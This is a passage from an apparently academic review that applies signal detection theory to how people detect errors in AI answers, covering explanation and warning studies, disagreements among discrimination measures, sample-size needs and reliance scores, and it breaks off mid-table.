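Explanatory text can also make evaluators stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and varied how much each recommendation said about the steps behind it. The evidence against wrong recommendations was always shown, and the models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But more detail made them reject more right recommendations. For the most affected model, the rate of wrongful rejection rose from 58% to 96%. A study that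 measured only overtrust would miss that such an evaluator needs help recognising good work.

### From radar to the oversight of AI

The theory took its modern form in the early 1950s, when statisticians and psychologists were working on problems such as how radar operators decide whether a blip on a noisy screen is an aircraft. An operator who reports every blip misses no aircraft, so the number of aircraft he reports is a poor measure of his eyesight. The idea of noisy inner evidence is older. In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed that the same weight feels slightly heavier or lighter each time a person lifts it, which explains why people sometimes misjudge which of two weights is heavier. The classic treatment of the theory is David Green and John Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), and researchers often cite a 1999 article by Harold Stanislaw and Natasha Todorov for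 the formulas.

Langer and colleagues applied the theory to human oversight of AI. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if overseers reliably detect the AI's errors, and that researchers should therefore study what affects error detection. They divide error detection into sensitivity, or how well people can detect errors, and response bias, or how inclined they are to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one. An overseer who lets errors through may be unable to see them, or may notice something odd but need more evidence before reporting it. Training in the subject might help an overseer who can't see the errors, but it might do little for one who sees signs of them and doesn't report them.

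Langer and colleagues count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. A researcher can score detection only after deciding which outputs are errors, and for fairness that means choosing a standard. Suppose one overseer thinks a hiring system should select equal shares of men and women, and another thinks it should ignore sex. They will disagree about which outputs are wrong. A researcher who adopts the first overseer's standard may record the second as having poor sensitivity even if she applies her own standard perfectly.

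In their version of the model, the signal is the AI's error, so a hit is rejecting a wrong answer (rate 1 − F) and a false alarm is rejecting a right one (rate 1 − H). Chen and colleagues use the same convention. Switching conventions leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a negative c in one paper can mean the same as a positive c in another.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) later placed the model in a broader account of oversight. For monitoring to succeed, the signs of an error must be available to overseers, who must then notice them and interpret them correctly. An explanation could help with any of these three conditions. It might reveal a hidden assumption, for example, or draw attention to a figure the overseer had skimmed past. Gaube and colleagues treat intervention as a separate process, which requires authority and a workable way to act.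 This limits what researchers can infer from verdicts at work, because an overseer who spots an error but has no power to stop it will look the same in the records as one who accepted it.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used this approach but counted following right advice as the hit, so their rates resemble H and F. They analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, and calculated the rates only for cases in which the person's own judgment differed from the AI's. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. The criterion is positive partly because the calculation leaves out cases where the person already agreed with the AI, so it is not comparable with the negative values from the used-car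 experiment.

Berger and colleagues also looked at 16 other conditions, most of which gave people some form of explanation, and found no clear overall pattern in d′ or c. This is only weak evidence that explanations have no effect. In 15 of the 16, people didn't give an answer before seeing the AI's help, so the researchers had to estimate the rates by comparing different groups. In three, people saw highlighted words or similar examples but not the AI's answer.

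### An interface that shifts the criterion

Benk and Miller (2026) used the theory in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* to compare five interfaces. They gave 290 people in the UK puzzles made of 16 words, some of them misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI help. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Of these, one saw only the recommendation, one also saw an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty, and one also had a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

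Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did:

| Interface | Change in c compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with exploration tool | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People who saw a recommendation were readier to say the theme was present, and the shift was largest when an explanation came with it. The groups that saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as those working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

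Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations lower people's standards of evidence, but their result could also come from people copying the AI on some puzzles. A hit in this experiment is correctly saying that a theme is present, whatever the AI recommended. People working alone leaned heavily towards saying that the theme was absent, with a baseline c of 1.16. If the AI recommended "present" more often than they chose it, copying some of its answers would have lowered their c. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to score the same verdicts by whether people accepted right and wrong recommendations.

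The results for explanations and d′ are also tentative. The extra shift of 0.15 with an explanation might come from the uncertainty cues shown beside it, and Benk and Miller report no direct test of that difference. Each phase had only ten puzzles, so estimates for individuals are rough and a modest change in d′ could easily have gone undetected.

They also say that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices, because people's knowledge of the task predicted their d′ but not their c. This doesn't follow, since knowledgeable people could have the same criterion as others on average and still respond less to a recommendation. The participants were also lay people with varying knowledge, and professionals may behave differently.

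### An instruction to distrust the AI

When evaluators accept answers too readily, the simplest remedy is to tell them to be careful. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this at Paderborn University with 131 people. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types according to rules they had to work out from examples, and others judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. Each task had a laboratory version and an online version, making four sub-studies. Everyone classified 216 images alone and then, in a second session, 216 with advice that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had generated. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

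Before the second session, one group read that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors. The other group also read that human intuition was a useful guide to such errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. Neither group saw any explanations.

Peters and Scharlau calculated d′ for the classification itself, such as telling real images from fake ones, and measured how much it improved between sessions. They used a Bayesian version of the model, which starts from the same equations written in terms of d′ and c:

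H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates for classifying the images. The method treats each person's d′ and c as draws from a distribution for the whole group, and estimates a range of plausible values for each. The range is wider where there are fewer trials. This is useful because wrong advice was much rarer than right advice, and a single calculated d′ would not show the difference in certainty.

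The warning did not help, and it may have made people slightly worse at using good advice. Average d′ rose by 0.85 in the group told to be cautious and by 0.89 in the other group. When the advice was wrong, it lowered d′ by 0.64 in the cautious group and 0.68 in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. When the advice was right, it raised d′ by about 1.4 in the cautious group and 1.5 in the other, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

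The published counts can also be used to calculate d′ and c for accepting the advice, which is closer to the question of oversight. The cautious group accepted 85.1% of right advice and 44.2% of wrong advice, and the other group accepted 85.9% and 46.0%. That gives a d′ of 1.19 for the cautious group and 1.17 for the other, with criteria of −0.45 and −0.49. The warning barely changed either the criterion or discrimination.

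It may have been too weak, since people read it once and then judged 216 images. Peters and Scharlau mention an earlier study in which a disclaimer did reduce overreliance, perhaps because it stayed on screen throughout. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a series of experiments with non-experts on a simulated medical task, warnings also reduced how much people adopted the AI's bias.

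### When an explanation exposes some errors and disguises others

An average d′ can hide opposite effects, as pooled accuracy can. Suppose half the AI's wrong answers in physics contain an arithmetic slip and the other half start from a wrong assumption. Without an explanation, the student accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of each kind of wrong answer. When she sees the working, she can redo the sums and find the slips, so she accepts only 10% of those answers. But the working makes the wrong assumptions look like standard physics, and she accepts 52% of those answers. She still accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong answers overall, so her average d′ doesn't change.

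Her d′ is about 1.8 for telling right answers from arithmetic slips and about 0.45 for telling them from wrong assumptions. But her overall F is the average of 10% and 52%, which is 31%, the same as before. So her overall d′ is still about 1, c is still 0, and pooled accuracy hasn't changed. A researcher who looked only at these overall figures might conclude that the working had no effect.

These opposite effects may not cancel out in use. If the next version of the AI makes no arithmetic slips, only the wrong assumptions remain, and the student's d′ falls to 0.45 even though she and the explanations have not changed. Because d′ depends on the kinds of errors the AI makes, a d′ measured on one AI's mistakes may not apply to another's. A change in the proportion of right answers does not by itself affect d′.

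Real explanations vary in this way. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. In the Paderborn sub-studies, the warning seemed to help in the laboratory version of the shapes task and to do harm in the online version. Each sub-study had only about 16 people per group, so chance could account for the difference, and Peters and Scharlau found no clear pattern in where the warning helped.

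The remedy is to sort the wrong answers by type before the experiment and report F separately for each. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with the statements people judge. It separates the ability to tell true from false, the overall readiness to believe, and the tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views. Someone who is lenient with claims that fit their views and strict with claims that don't can have a neutral criterion on average. Sorting helps only if the researcher has thought of the relevant types, and when the AI is usually right, it is harder to collect enough wrong answers of each type to estimate F.

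## When measures of discrimination disagree, and what a study needs

The measure d′ is unaffected by an evaluator's readiness to accept answers only if the evidence behind each verdict follows two normal curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. Other measures of discrimination rest on other assumptions. If an explanation makes an evaluator much readier to accept answers, a study can report harm, benefit or no effect depending on which measure it uses.

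### One change, three conclusions

Suppose the student accepts 69% of right answers (H) and 31% of wrong ones (F) when she sees no explanation. With a very persuasive kind of explanation, she accepts 97.7% of right answers and 84.1% of wrong ones. The table gives three measures of this change. The log-odds of a rate r is ln(r/(1 − r)), and the log-odds difference is the log-odds of H minus the log-odds of F.

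| Measure | No explanation | With explanation | Apparent effect on discrimination | H that would keep the measure constant at F = 84.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H − F | 0.38 | 0.14 | Harm | 122% |
| d′ | 1.0 | 1.0 | None | 97.7% |
| Log-odds difference | 1.6 | 2.1 | Benefit | 96.3% |

The measures disagree because each one implies a different shape for the ROC curve. A constant H − F gives a straight line with a slope of 1. A constant d′ gives the bowed curve from the previous section. A constant log-odds difference also gives a bowed curve, the one that logistic distributions of evidence would produce. Logistic distributions resemble normal ones but have heavier tails. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, argues that any score calculated from a single pair of H and F implies a theory of how the evaluator decides, even if the researcher chose that score to avoid having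 a theory.

The last column shows why H − F is a poor measure of discrimination here. If the student accepts 84.1% of wrong answers, keeping a gap of 38 points would require her to accept 122% of right ones. The gap has to shrink as acceptance approaches 100%. The other two measures predict values of H only 1.4 points apart, so a researcher would need several hundred right answers at that level of leniency to see which prediction was better. At moderate rates, the two predictions hardly differ.

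H − F describes the student's decisions correctly if the AI is right half the time, because pooled accuracy is then ½ + (H − F)/2. Her accuracy falls from 69% to 57%, so her decisions are worse, but the fall doesn't show that she has become less able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The three measures can disagree only if H and F move in the same direction. If an explanation raises H and lowers F, all three improve. Even when both rates rise, the measures often agree. For example, showing the photo and specification verdicts reduced all three measures on the used-car listings where those verdicts matched.

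### The usual interaction test

Researchers often test whether an explanation is informative by fitting a regression to the verdicts:

acceptance = b₀ + b₁(right) + b₂(explained) + b₃(right × explained)

Here "right" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "explained" is 1 if the evaluator saw an explanation. The interaction, b₃, is the explanation's effect on right answers minus its effect on wrong ones. A positive b₃ looks like evidence of better discrimination.

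But b₃ depends on the scale on which the regression models acceptance. In a linear model or an analysis of variance on acceptance rates, b₃ is the change in H − F. In a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of acceptance, it is the change in the log-odds difference. In a probit regression, which models z, it is the change in d′. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, point out that probit regression is formally the same as the equal-width signal detection model. For the student, b₃ is −0.24 in the linear model, +0.48 in the logistic model and 0 in the probit model.

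A larger sample makes this disagreement worse. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers in each condition, the linear interaction is about 3.2 standard errors below zero, so a researcher would report significant harm, while the logistic interaction is only 0.6 standard errors above zero. With 2,000 of each, the logistic interaction is 2.8 standard errors above zero, so two researchers with the same data could report significant effects in opposite directions, and both results would replicate.

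The simplest precaution is to fit all three models and check whether the interaction has the same sign in each. If not, the study needs more information about the shape of the ROC curve before it can support a claim about discrimination.

### How psychologists misread their own interactions

Psychologists have made this mistake on a large scale. In *When more data steer us wrong* (2014), Rotello, Heit and Dubé describe findings that laboratories replicated for decades but misread. One is belief bias, the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. For example, many people accept that if all flowers have petals and all roses have petals, then all roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. Someone who accepts an AI's answer because the explanation sounds plausible may be making a similar error.

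A 2010 experiment by Dubé, Rotello and Heit produced typical results:

| Conclusion | Valid arguments called valid (H) | Invalid arguments called valid (F) | H − F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believable | 86% | 61% | 25 points |
| Unbelievable | 68% | 32% | 36 points |

For about 30 years, researchers took the larger gap in the second row to mean that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions, and they built theories to explain why. Dubé and his co-authors also asked people how confident they were, which let them plot full ROC curves. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on the same bowed curve. Believability had made people more willing to say "valid" without changing how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones.

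The ordinary d′ would not have settled this, because it is still lower for the believable conclusions (0.80) than for the unbelievable ones (0.94), although the gap is smaller than H − F suggests. Both points fall on one curve only if the evidence from valid arguments is about 1.2 times as widely spread as the evidence from invalid ones. Dubé and his co-authors therefore used a measure that allows unequal spreads.

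Klauer and Kellen objected in 2011, after re-analysing the new data along with older data. They argued that the ROC curve is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they had in most earlier studies. If so, curves drawn from confidence ratings may be a poor guide to the older results. Kellen and Dubé later worked with Trippas and colleagues on the re-analysis of 22 studies with confidence ratings, covering 993 people. It supported part of each side's case. Believability had no general effect on discrimination, although it seemed to have an effect that varied with people's reasoning ability. But the ROC curves were not systematically lopsided once the model allowed for differences between people and between arguments, so d′ would have been adequate. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, used a different signal detection model and also concluded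 that people accept believable conclusions more readily, rather than discriminating less well.

Misreading this measure changed how police run line-ups. Researchers compared showing a witness all the photographs at once with showing them one at a time, and scored each method by H/F, the ratio of correct to false identifications. The one-at-a-time method scored higher, 7.72 against 5.78, and about a third of American police precincts adopted it. But H/F rises whenever a witness becomes more cautious. Similarly, an evaluator with a d′ of 1 has a ratio of 2.2 if she accepts 69% of right answers, and 3.1 if she accepts only 50%. When researchers plotted ROC curves for 5,411 witnesses, they did not find the one-at-a-time method more accurate in any experiment, and they found some evidence in every experiment that it was less accurate. "False trust" in AI answers also depends on this ratio, so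 it too changes with the evaluator's caution.

### The dispute over fake-news games

The closest parallel to research on AI explanations is a dispute over games that teach people to spot fake news. In *Bad News*, the player runs a fake news operation and learns its tricks, such as impersonating someone or inventing a conspiracy. In most studies, people rated the reliability of headlines before and after playing. Their ratings of fake headlines fell more than their ratings of true ones, and researchers concluded that the game had taught players to detect misinformation.

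General suspicion can produce the same pattern when the ROC curve is bowed. Suppose a reader with a d′ of 1 believes 93% of true headlines and 69% of fake ones, then becomes stricter and believes 84% of true ones and 50% of fake ones. Belief in fake headlines falls by 19 points and belief in true ones by only 9, but the reader is no better at telling them apart.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, re-analysed 13 sets of results from five papers on *Bad News* and a similar game, with a total of 17,867 participants. They used participants' ratings of headlines to calculate the area under each person's ROC curve. From the first test to the second, this area rose by 0.17 standard deviations for people who played one of the games and by 0.09 for people who played *Tetris* or nothing. The difference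 of 0.08 was not significant (p = 0.606). The players' general tendency to rate headlines as unreliable, measured separately, rose by 0.41 standard deviations more than the others' (p = 0.012).

The games' supporters responded with a larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) applied a hierarchical signal detection model to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. The psychologist Tom Stafford, who reviews the dispute in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this persuasive but notes that all the data came from one extended research group. If the group's experiments shared a flaw, such as unrealistically obvious fake headlines, adding more experiments would not remove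 it.

In an experiment with 1,002 people in India, discrimination improved by an unusually large 0.45 standard deviations after participants played *Bad News*. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set might have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants, swapped the two sets for about half of them, and found no significant change in discrimination. People who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve significantly either, so easier headlines may not explain the first result. The samples also differed, since the original participants were recruited through Indian universities and the later ones through a recruitment website.

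Signal detection theory shifted the dispute from belief in fake headlines to the ability to tell them from true ones, but two groups that both used it reached opposite conclusions. They still disagree about which experiments to include, how well the headlines in those experiments represent real news, and how to combine the results.

### What confidence ratings add

The assumption of equal widths can fail for AI answers too. An explanation might make some right answers easy to check and leave others as doubtful as before, which would spread out the evidence from right answers. In research on memory and perception, evidence from the items people are looking for often varies more than evidence from the other items.

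Suppose the evidence from wrong answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence from right answers has a mean and a standard deviation of 1.25. The student rates each answer on the six-point scale from the previous section, and the researcher chooses which ratings to count as acceptance:

| Ratings counted as acceptance | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
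| 6 only | 42% | 7% | −0.2 | −1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 and 6 | 58% | 16% | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 to 6 | 73% | 31% | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 to 6 | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 to 6 | 92% | 69% | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

All five rows come from the same evidence, yet d′ falls steadily as the cut-off becomes more lenient. If an explanation moved the student's cut-off from the third row to the fifth, a researcher who had only the student's accept-or-reject verdicts would report that the student's d′ had dropped by 0.2.

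The ratings expose the problem. With equal widths, z(H) would rise by as much as z(F) from row to row. Here it rises by 0.4 for every 0.5, a slope of 0.8, which is the standard deviation for wrong answers divided by the one for right answers. A researcher who knows both standard deviations can replace d′ with

dₐ = √2 × (difference between the means) / √(σ²_right + σ²_wrong)

which is 1.10 whatever the cut-off. The area under the ROC curve is another option. Joining the points with straight lines slightly underestimates it when the curve is bowed. For the student, this method gives 0.77, where the true figure is 0.78.

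Ratings help only if the researcher uses them in this way. Many studies of AI advice ask people to rate their trust in each answer, then compare the mean rating for right answers with the mean for wrong ones. Higham and co-authors showed that this comparison depends on where people place their cut-offs. The difference between the two means equals H − F added up over all the cut-offs, so it has the same flaw as a single H − F. For the student, it is 1.76, the sum of the five gaps in the table.

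The two curves should also overlap. If people who see explanations give nearly every answer a 5 or a 6, their points bunch in the top right corner of the plot, and the area under the rest of their curve is mostly guesswork.

Wixted recommends a simpler method for researchers who only want to measure discrimination. They can show the evaluator a right and a wrong answer together and ask which is right. She has to choose one, so her readiness to accept answers doesn't affect her score, and the percentage she gets right is a fair measure of discrimination. For AI answers, each could come with its own explanation. The method doesn't measure how often she would accept a wrong answer shown alone, which is how most people see AI output, so it can supplement a study of acceptance but not replace one.

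### Small counts and group averages

Most participants judge only a few answers, and many accept all the right ones or none of the wrong ones. With so few answers, the usual correction of adding 0.5 to each of the four cells has a large effect. A participant who makes no mistakes gets a d′ of 2.6 after judging four right and four wrong answers, but 4.1 after judging 25 of each.

If the numbers of right and wrong answers are unequal, the correction can make d′ show discrimination where there is none. Suppose someone judges 12 right and 4 wrong answers and accepts them all. Her corrected H is 12.5/13, or 96%, and her corrected F is 4.5/5, or 90%, which gives a d′ of 0.49. An explanation that made people who were guessing accept everything would therefore appear to help them discriminate. Making the additions proportional to the number of answers of each kind prevents this. Here that means adding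 0.75 to the accepted right answers and 0.25 to the accepted wrong ones, and twice those amounts to the respective totals, which makes both rates 94%.

Pooling everyone's verdicts before calculating d′ avoids infinite values but can make d′ too low when some people are more lenient than others. Suppose one person accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones, and another accepts 97.7% and 84.1%. Each has a d′ of 1. Their average rates are 83% and 58%, which give a d′ of only 0.78. If an explanation makes some people much more lenient and leaves others alone, the pooled d′ can fall even though nobody's discrimination has changed.

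Pooling over answers can distort the result in the same way, because some right answers are much more convincing than others. A hierarchical model, like the one Trippas and colleagues used, estimates separate values for people and for items and pulls the extreme ones towards the average. Researchers can fit it as a probit regression, without correcting for rates of 0 or 100%.

### How many judgments a comparison needs

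If n_R is the number of right answers judged and n_W the number of wrong ones, the sampling variance of d′ is approximately

H(1 − H) / [n_R φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n_W φ(z(F))²]

where φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x. With 100 answers of each kind, an H of 69% and an F of 31%, the standard error is about 0.19. So the 95% interval for a d′ of 1 runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.4.

The estimate is less precise when wrong answers are scarce. If the same 200 judgments cover 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the standard error rises to 0.31. It rises to the same value with 100 of each if the evaluator is as lenient as the student with the persuasive explanation. Estimates in a study of blanket acceptance therefore become less precise as the effect gets stronger.

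Comparing two conditions takes far more data. Suppose an explanation raises d′ from 1.0 to 1.2. An unbiased evaluator would then accept right answers about 3.5 percentage points more often and wrong ones about 3.5 points less often. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 1,350 judgments of right answers and 1,350 of wrong ones in each condition. That is 5,400 judgments in total, or 675 people if each judges eight answers, whereas the entrance exam experiment had 25 people in the group that saw arguments.

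These figures treat every judgment as independent, but judgments by the same person are correlated, since some people accept nearly everything. If each person judges m answers of a kind and the correlation between one person's judgments is ρ, the variance of the average rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 answers and a correlation of 0.05, the variance nearly doubles. Showing each person both conditions removes much of this added variance from the comparison between them.

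Adding participants can't make up for having too few different answers. Suppose the effect of an explanation on acceptance varies across wrong answers with a standard deviation of 20 points. A study with eight wrong answers would then have a standard error of at least 7 points for its average effect on F, however many people take part.

Studies are usually too small, so many report that the interaction between explanation and correctness was not significant. This does not show that the explanation affected right and wrong answers equally. For the used-car experiment, the published rates put the effect of explanations on d′ at +0.08, with a 95% interval from about −0.11 to +0.27 even if we ignore clustering. That interval includes both a modest loss and a useful gain. The result for the fake-news games is equally inconclusive. The difference between players and non-players was 0.08 standard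 deviations, with an interval from about −0.22 to +0.38, which is compatible with the improvement that Simchon and colleagues found. This comparison is too imprecise to support the claim in Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's title that the games "do not improve discrimination".

One significant result and one non-significant result also don't show that the two effects differ. A study with 12 right answers and 4 wrong ones per person may find a significant rise in H but not in F simply because it measured H more precisely.

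To show that an explanation leaves discrimination unchanged, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest change they would consider unimportant, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit in both directions. If the limit is 0.2 either way, this takes about 1,500 judgments of each kind per condition, slightly more than are needed to detect a difference of 0.2.

### What a study should contain

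A study most needs a large and varied set of wrong answers. Rotello and colleagues describe a project in which 31 laboratories tested whether describing a culprit makes witnesses worse at picking him out of a line-up. More than 4,000 people took part, but every line-up included the culprit, so nobody could tell whether the description had damaged the witnesses' memory or made them reluctant to choose. A study of AI explanations that includes only right answers has the same problem, and one with three or four wrong answers is not much better. Researchers should include more errors than the AI would normally make, draw them from real AI output where possible, and sort them by type in advance.

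Raising the share of errors lowers the AI's accuracy, so researchers should report the resulting accuracy and decide what to tell participants about it. People's beliefs about the mix of right and wrong answers can strongly affect their threshold. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, describe an experiment in which one group was told that 85% of a set of arguments were valid and another was told 15%. Half the arguments were valid for both groups, but the first group called arguments valid about 30 percentage points more often. People can also learn the mix as they go. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suggest that some players became more suspicious partly because most of the headlines they had rated were fake. Every condition should therefore have the same mix and the same instructions.

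A no-explanation condition shows the effect of the AI's answer alone, but it can't show which property of an explanation matters. Two more controls help with that. A vacuous explanation, like the generic filler that Cai and colleagues gave to AI judges, measures the effect of explanatory text with no relevant content. A mismatched explanation has real content that doesn't support the answer shown, because it was taken from another question or supports a different answer. If people accept answers as readily with either control as with the real explanation, the explanation's content probably isn't what persuaded them. If they accept fewer answers with the mismatched explanation, they are at least reading it, although noticing that a text is about the wrong question is much easier than finding a flawed step in a derivation.

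Each question should appear in every condition, with different participants seeing it in different conditions. Otherwise, an explanation can seem helpful just because the questions shown with it were easier. The analysis should account for differences between questions and between people, and let the effect of the explanation vary across both. Without this, a result that depends on a few unusual questions will look more certain than it is.

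Participants should give a verdict and then a confidence rating. The verdict shows what they would do in practice, and the ratings give the rest of the ROC curve. Researchers should choose their main measure before seeing the data and say what shape of curve it assumes.

The paper should report H and F separately for every condition, with the number of judgments behind each and a confidence interval. Readers can then calculate d′, the log-odds difference, or what the pooled accuracy would be for an AI with a different error rate. If the researchers also publish the individual verdicts, others can fit a different model, as they did with the data on belief bias and fake news.

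## Appropriate-reliance scores based on the evaluator's first answer

Researchers who use the sequential design can limit scoring to cases where the evaluator's first answer differs from the AI's. Two scores of this kind are now common. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used at least one of them.

### From first answer to final answer

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, start from a sequence of first answer, AI advice and final answer. Each can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. On a two-option question, the first answer and the advice agree in four of these, and the scores leave those four out. The other four give two rates:

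- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps her answer.

Suppose someone judges whether 200 hotel reviews are genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that is right on half of them. Without the advice, she is right 60% of the time, both on the reviews the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong.

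| First answer | AI advice | Cases | She ends up with the AI's answer | She ends up with the other answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Her RAIR is 16/40, or 40%, and her RSR is 45/60, or 75%. When she and the AI disagree at first, she accepts 40% of right advice and 25% of wrong advice. RAIR is therefore H and RSR is 1 − F, with both calculated only from cases of initial disagreement.

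Over all 200 reviews, including those on which she and the AI agreed from the start, H is 76% and F is 55%. If she never abandons an answer that the AI confirms, and alone she is right on a share a of the questions the AI gets right and a share b of those it gets wrong, then

H = a + (1 − a) × RAIR

F = 1 − b × RSR

H and F thus depend on both the evaluator's own skill and her response to the advice. The two scores are meant to isolate her response.

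### One shift can look like a gain and a loss

If a person follows right and wrong advice equally often, her RAIR and RSR add up to 100%. She can have an RSR of 90% without recognising any errors in the advice, just by rarely changing her mind.

Suppose an explanation now makes the woman in the example readier to switch. She follows right advice in 24 of the 40 cases and keeps her right answer in only 34 of the 60. RAIR has risen from 40% to 60% and RSR has fallen from 75% to 57%. A paper might report that the explanation helped people use good advice but weakened their resistance to bad advice, and look for a cause of each. But d′ within these cases is 0.42 both before and after, so a single shift in the criterion accounts for both changes. (Whether she ought to switch more often is a separate question, which decision theorists measure as reliance loss, apart from discrimination loss.)

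The fall in RSR can also be too small to notice. A cautious person with an RAIR of 15% and an RSR of 98% can move to 26% and 95% while their d′ stays at about 1. A study would probably detect the 11-point rise much more easily than the 3-point fall, and would report better use of right advice with no fall in RSR.

RAIR and RSR can move in opposite directions in real data. In *More Isn't Always Better*, people received advice from three AIs at once. On every task, RAIR was higher when the AIs agreed with one another, and RSR was higher when they didn't.

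*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) combines the scores by dividing RAIR by 1 − RSR, so a ratio of 1 means no discrimination. This is the same H/F ratio that misled police about line-ups. In the example, it falls from 1.6 to 1.4 although d′ is unchanged.

Bo and colleagues gave 400 people advice from a language model on law school admission questions and tried three ways of improving their reliance. Highlighting the words the model was unsure of, or hinting at its answer without stating it, made people follow less advice, both right and wrong. The ratio rose in both cases, but not significantly. A plain disclaimer raised both RAIR and RSR, and it raised the ratio significantly. But the law school task had only two questions, and the disclaimer brought no such improvement when people estimated the number of beans in a jar.

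### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tested their scores on 200 people and later excluded one. Each person classified 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer. The AI was right on eight of the 16. For one group, software also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

| | RAIR | RSR | Sum | Accuracy of first answers | Accuracy of final answers |
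| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 101.5% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| With highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 108.3% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People in the first group mostly stuck with their first answers. They followed 29.6% of right advice and 28.1% of wrong advice, which suggests they could barely tell the two apart. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the group's RSR of 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

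The highlighting raised RAIR by 9 points (p = 0.05), while RSR fell by a non-significant 2 points (p = 0.54). These results don't rule out that people simply relied on the AI more, although Schemmer and colleagues argue that this would have lowered RSR significantly. If people had relied on the AI more without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, RSR would have fallen by about 9 points. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval for the change in RSR that runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, which just includes that fall. A study of this size would miss a true 9-point fall nearly 40% of the time. In a smaller pretest, the same team had seen signs that explanations did lower RSR.

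The accuracy figures are better evidence that the highlighting helped, because accepting every answer from an AI that is right half the time can't raise accuracy. People who saw the highlighting gained 2.5 points between their first and final answers, while the others lost 1.6, a significant difference (p = 0.02). But part of that difference comes from the highlighting group's lower initial accuracy, and the final accuracies did not differ significantly. I think this is weak evidence that the highlighting made people slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

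People who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, which is consistent with accepting its advice more readily. Both associations were clearly significant. The highlighting had no detectable effect on trust.

### Similar pictures as explanations

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, compared several kinds of explanation. They asked 274 people to name the species of bird in 12 photographs, with a reference picture of each species to help. The AI was right on seven. One group saw only its answer. Another also saw which parts of the photograph had influenced the AI, a third saw the two most similar pictures from its training data, and a fourth saw those similar pictures with the influential parts marked. The last two columns here come from applying the signal detection formulas to the published averages:

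| Explanation | RAIR | RSR | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 0.99 | 0.72 |
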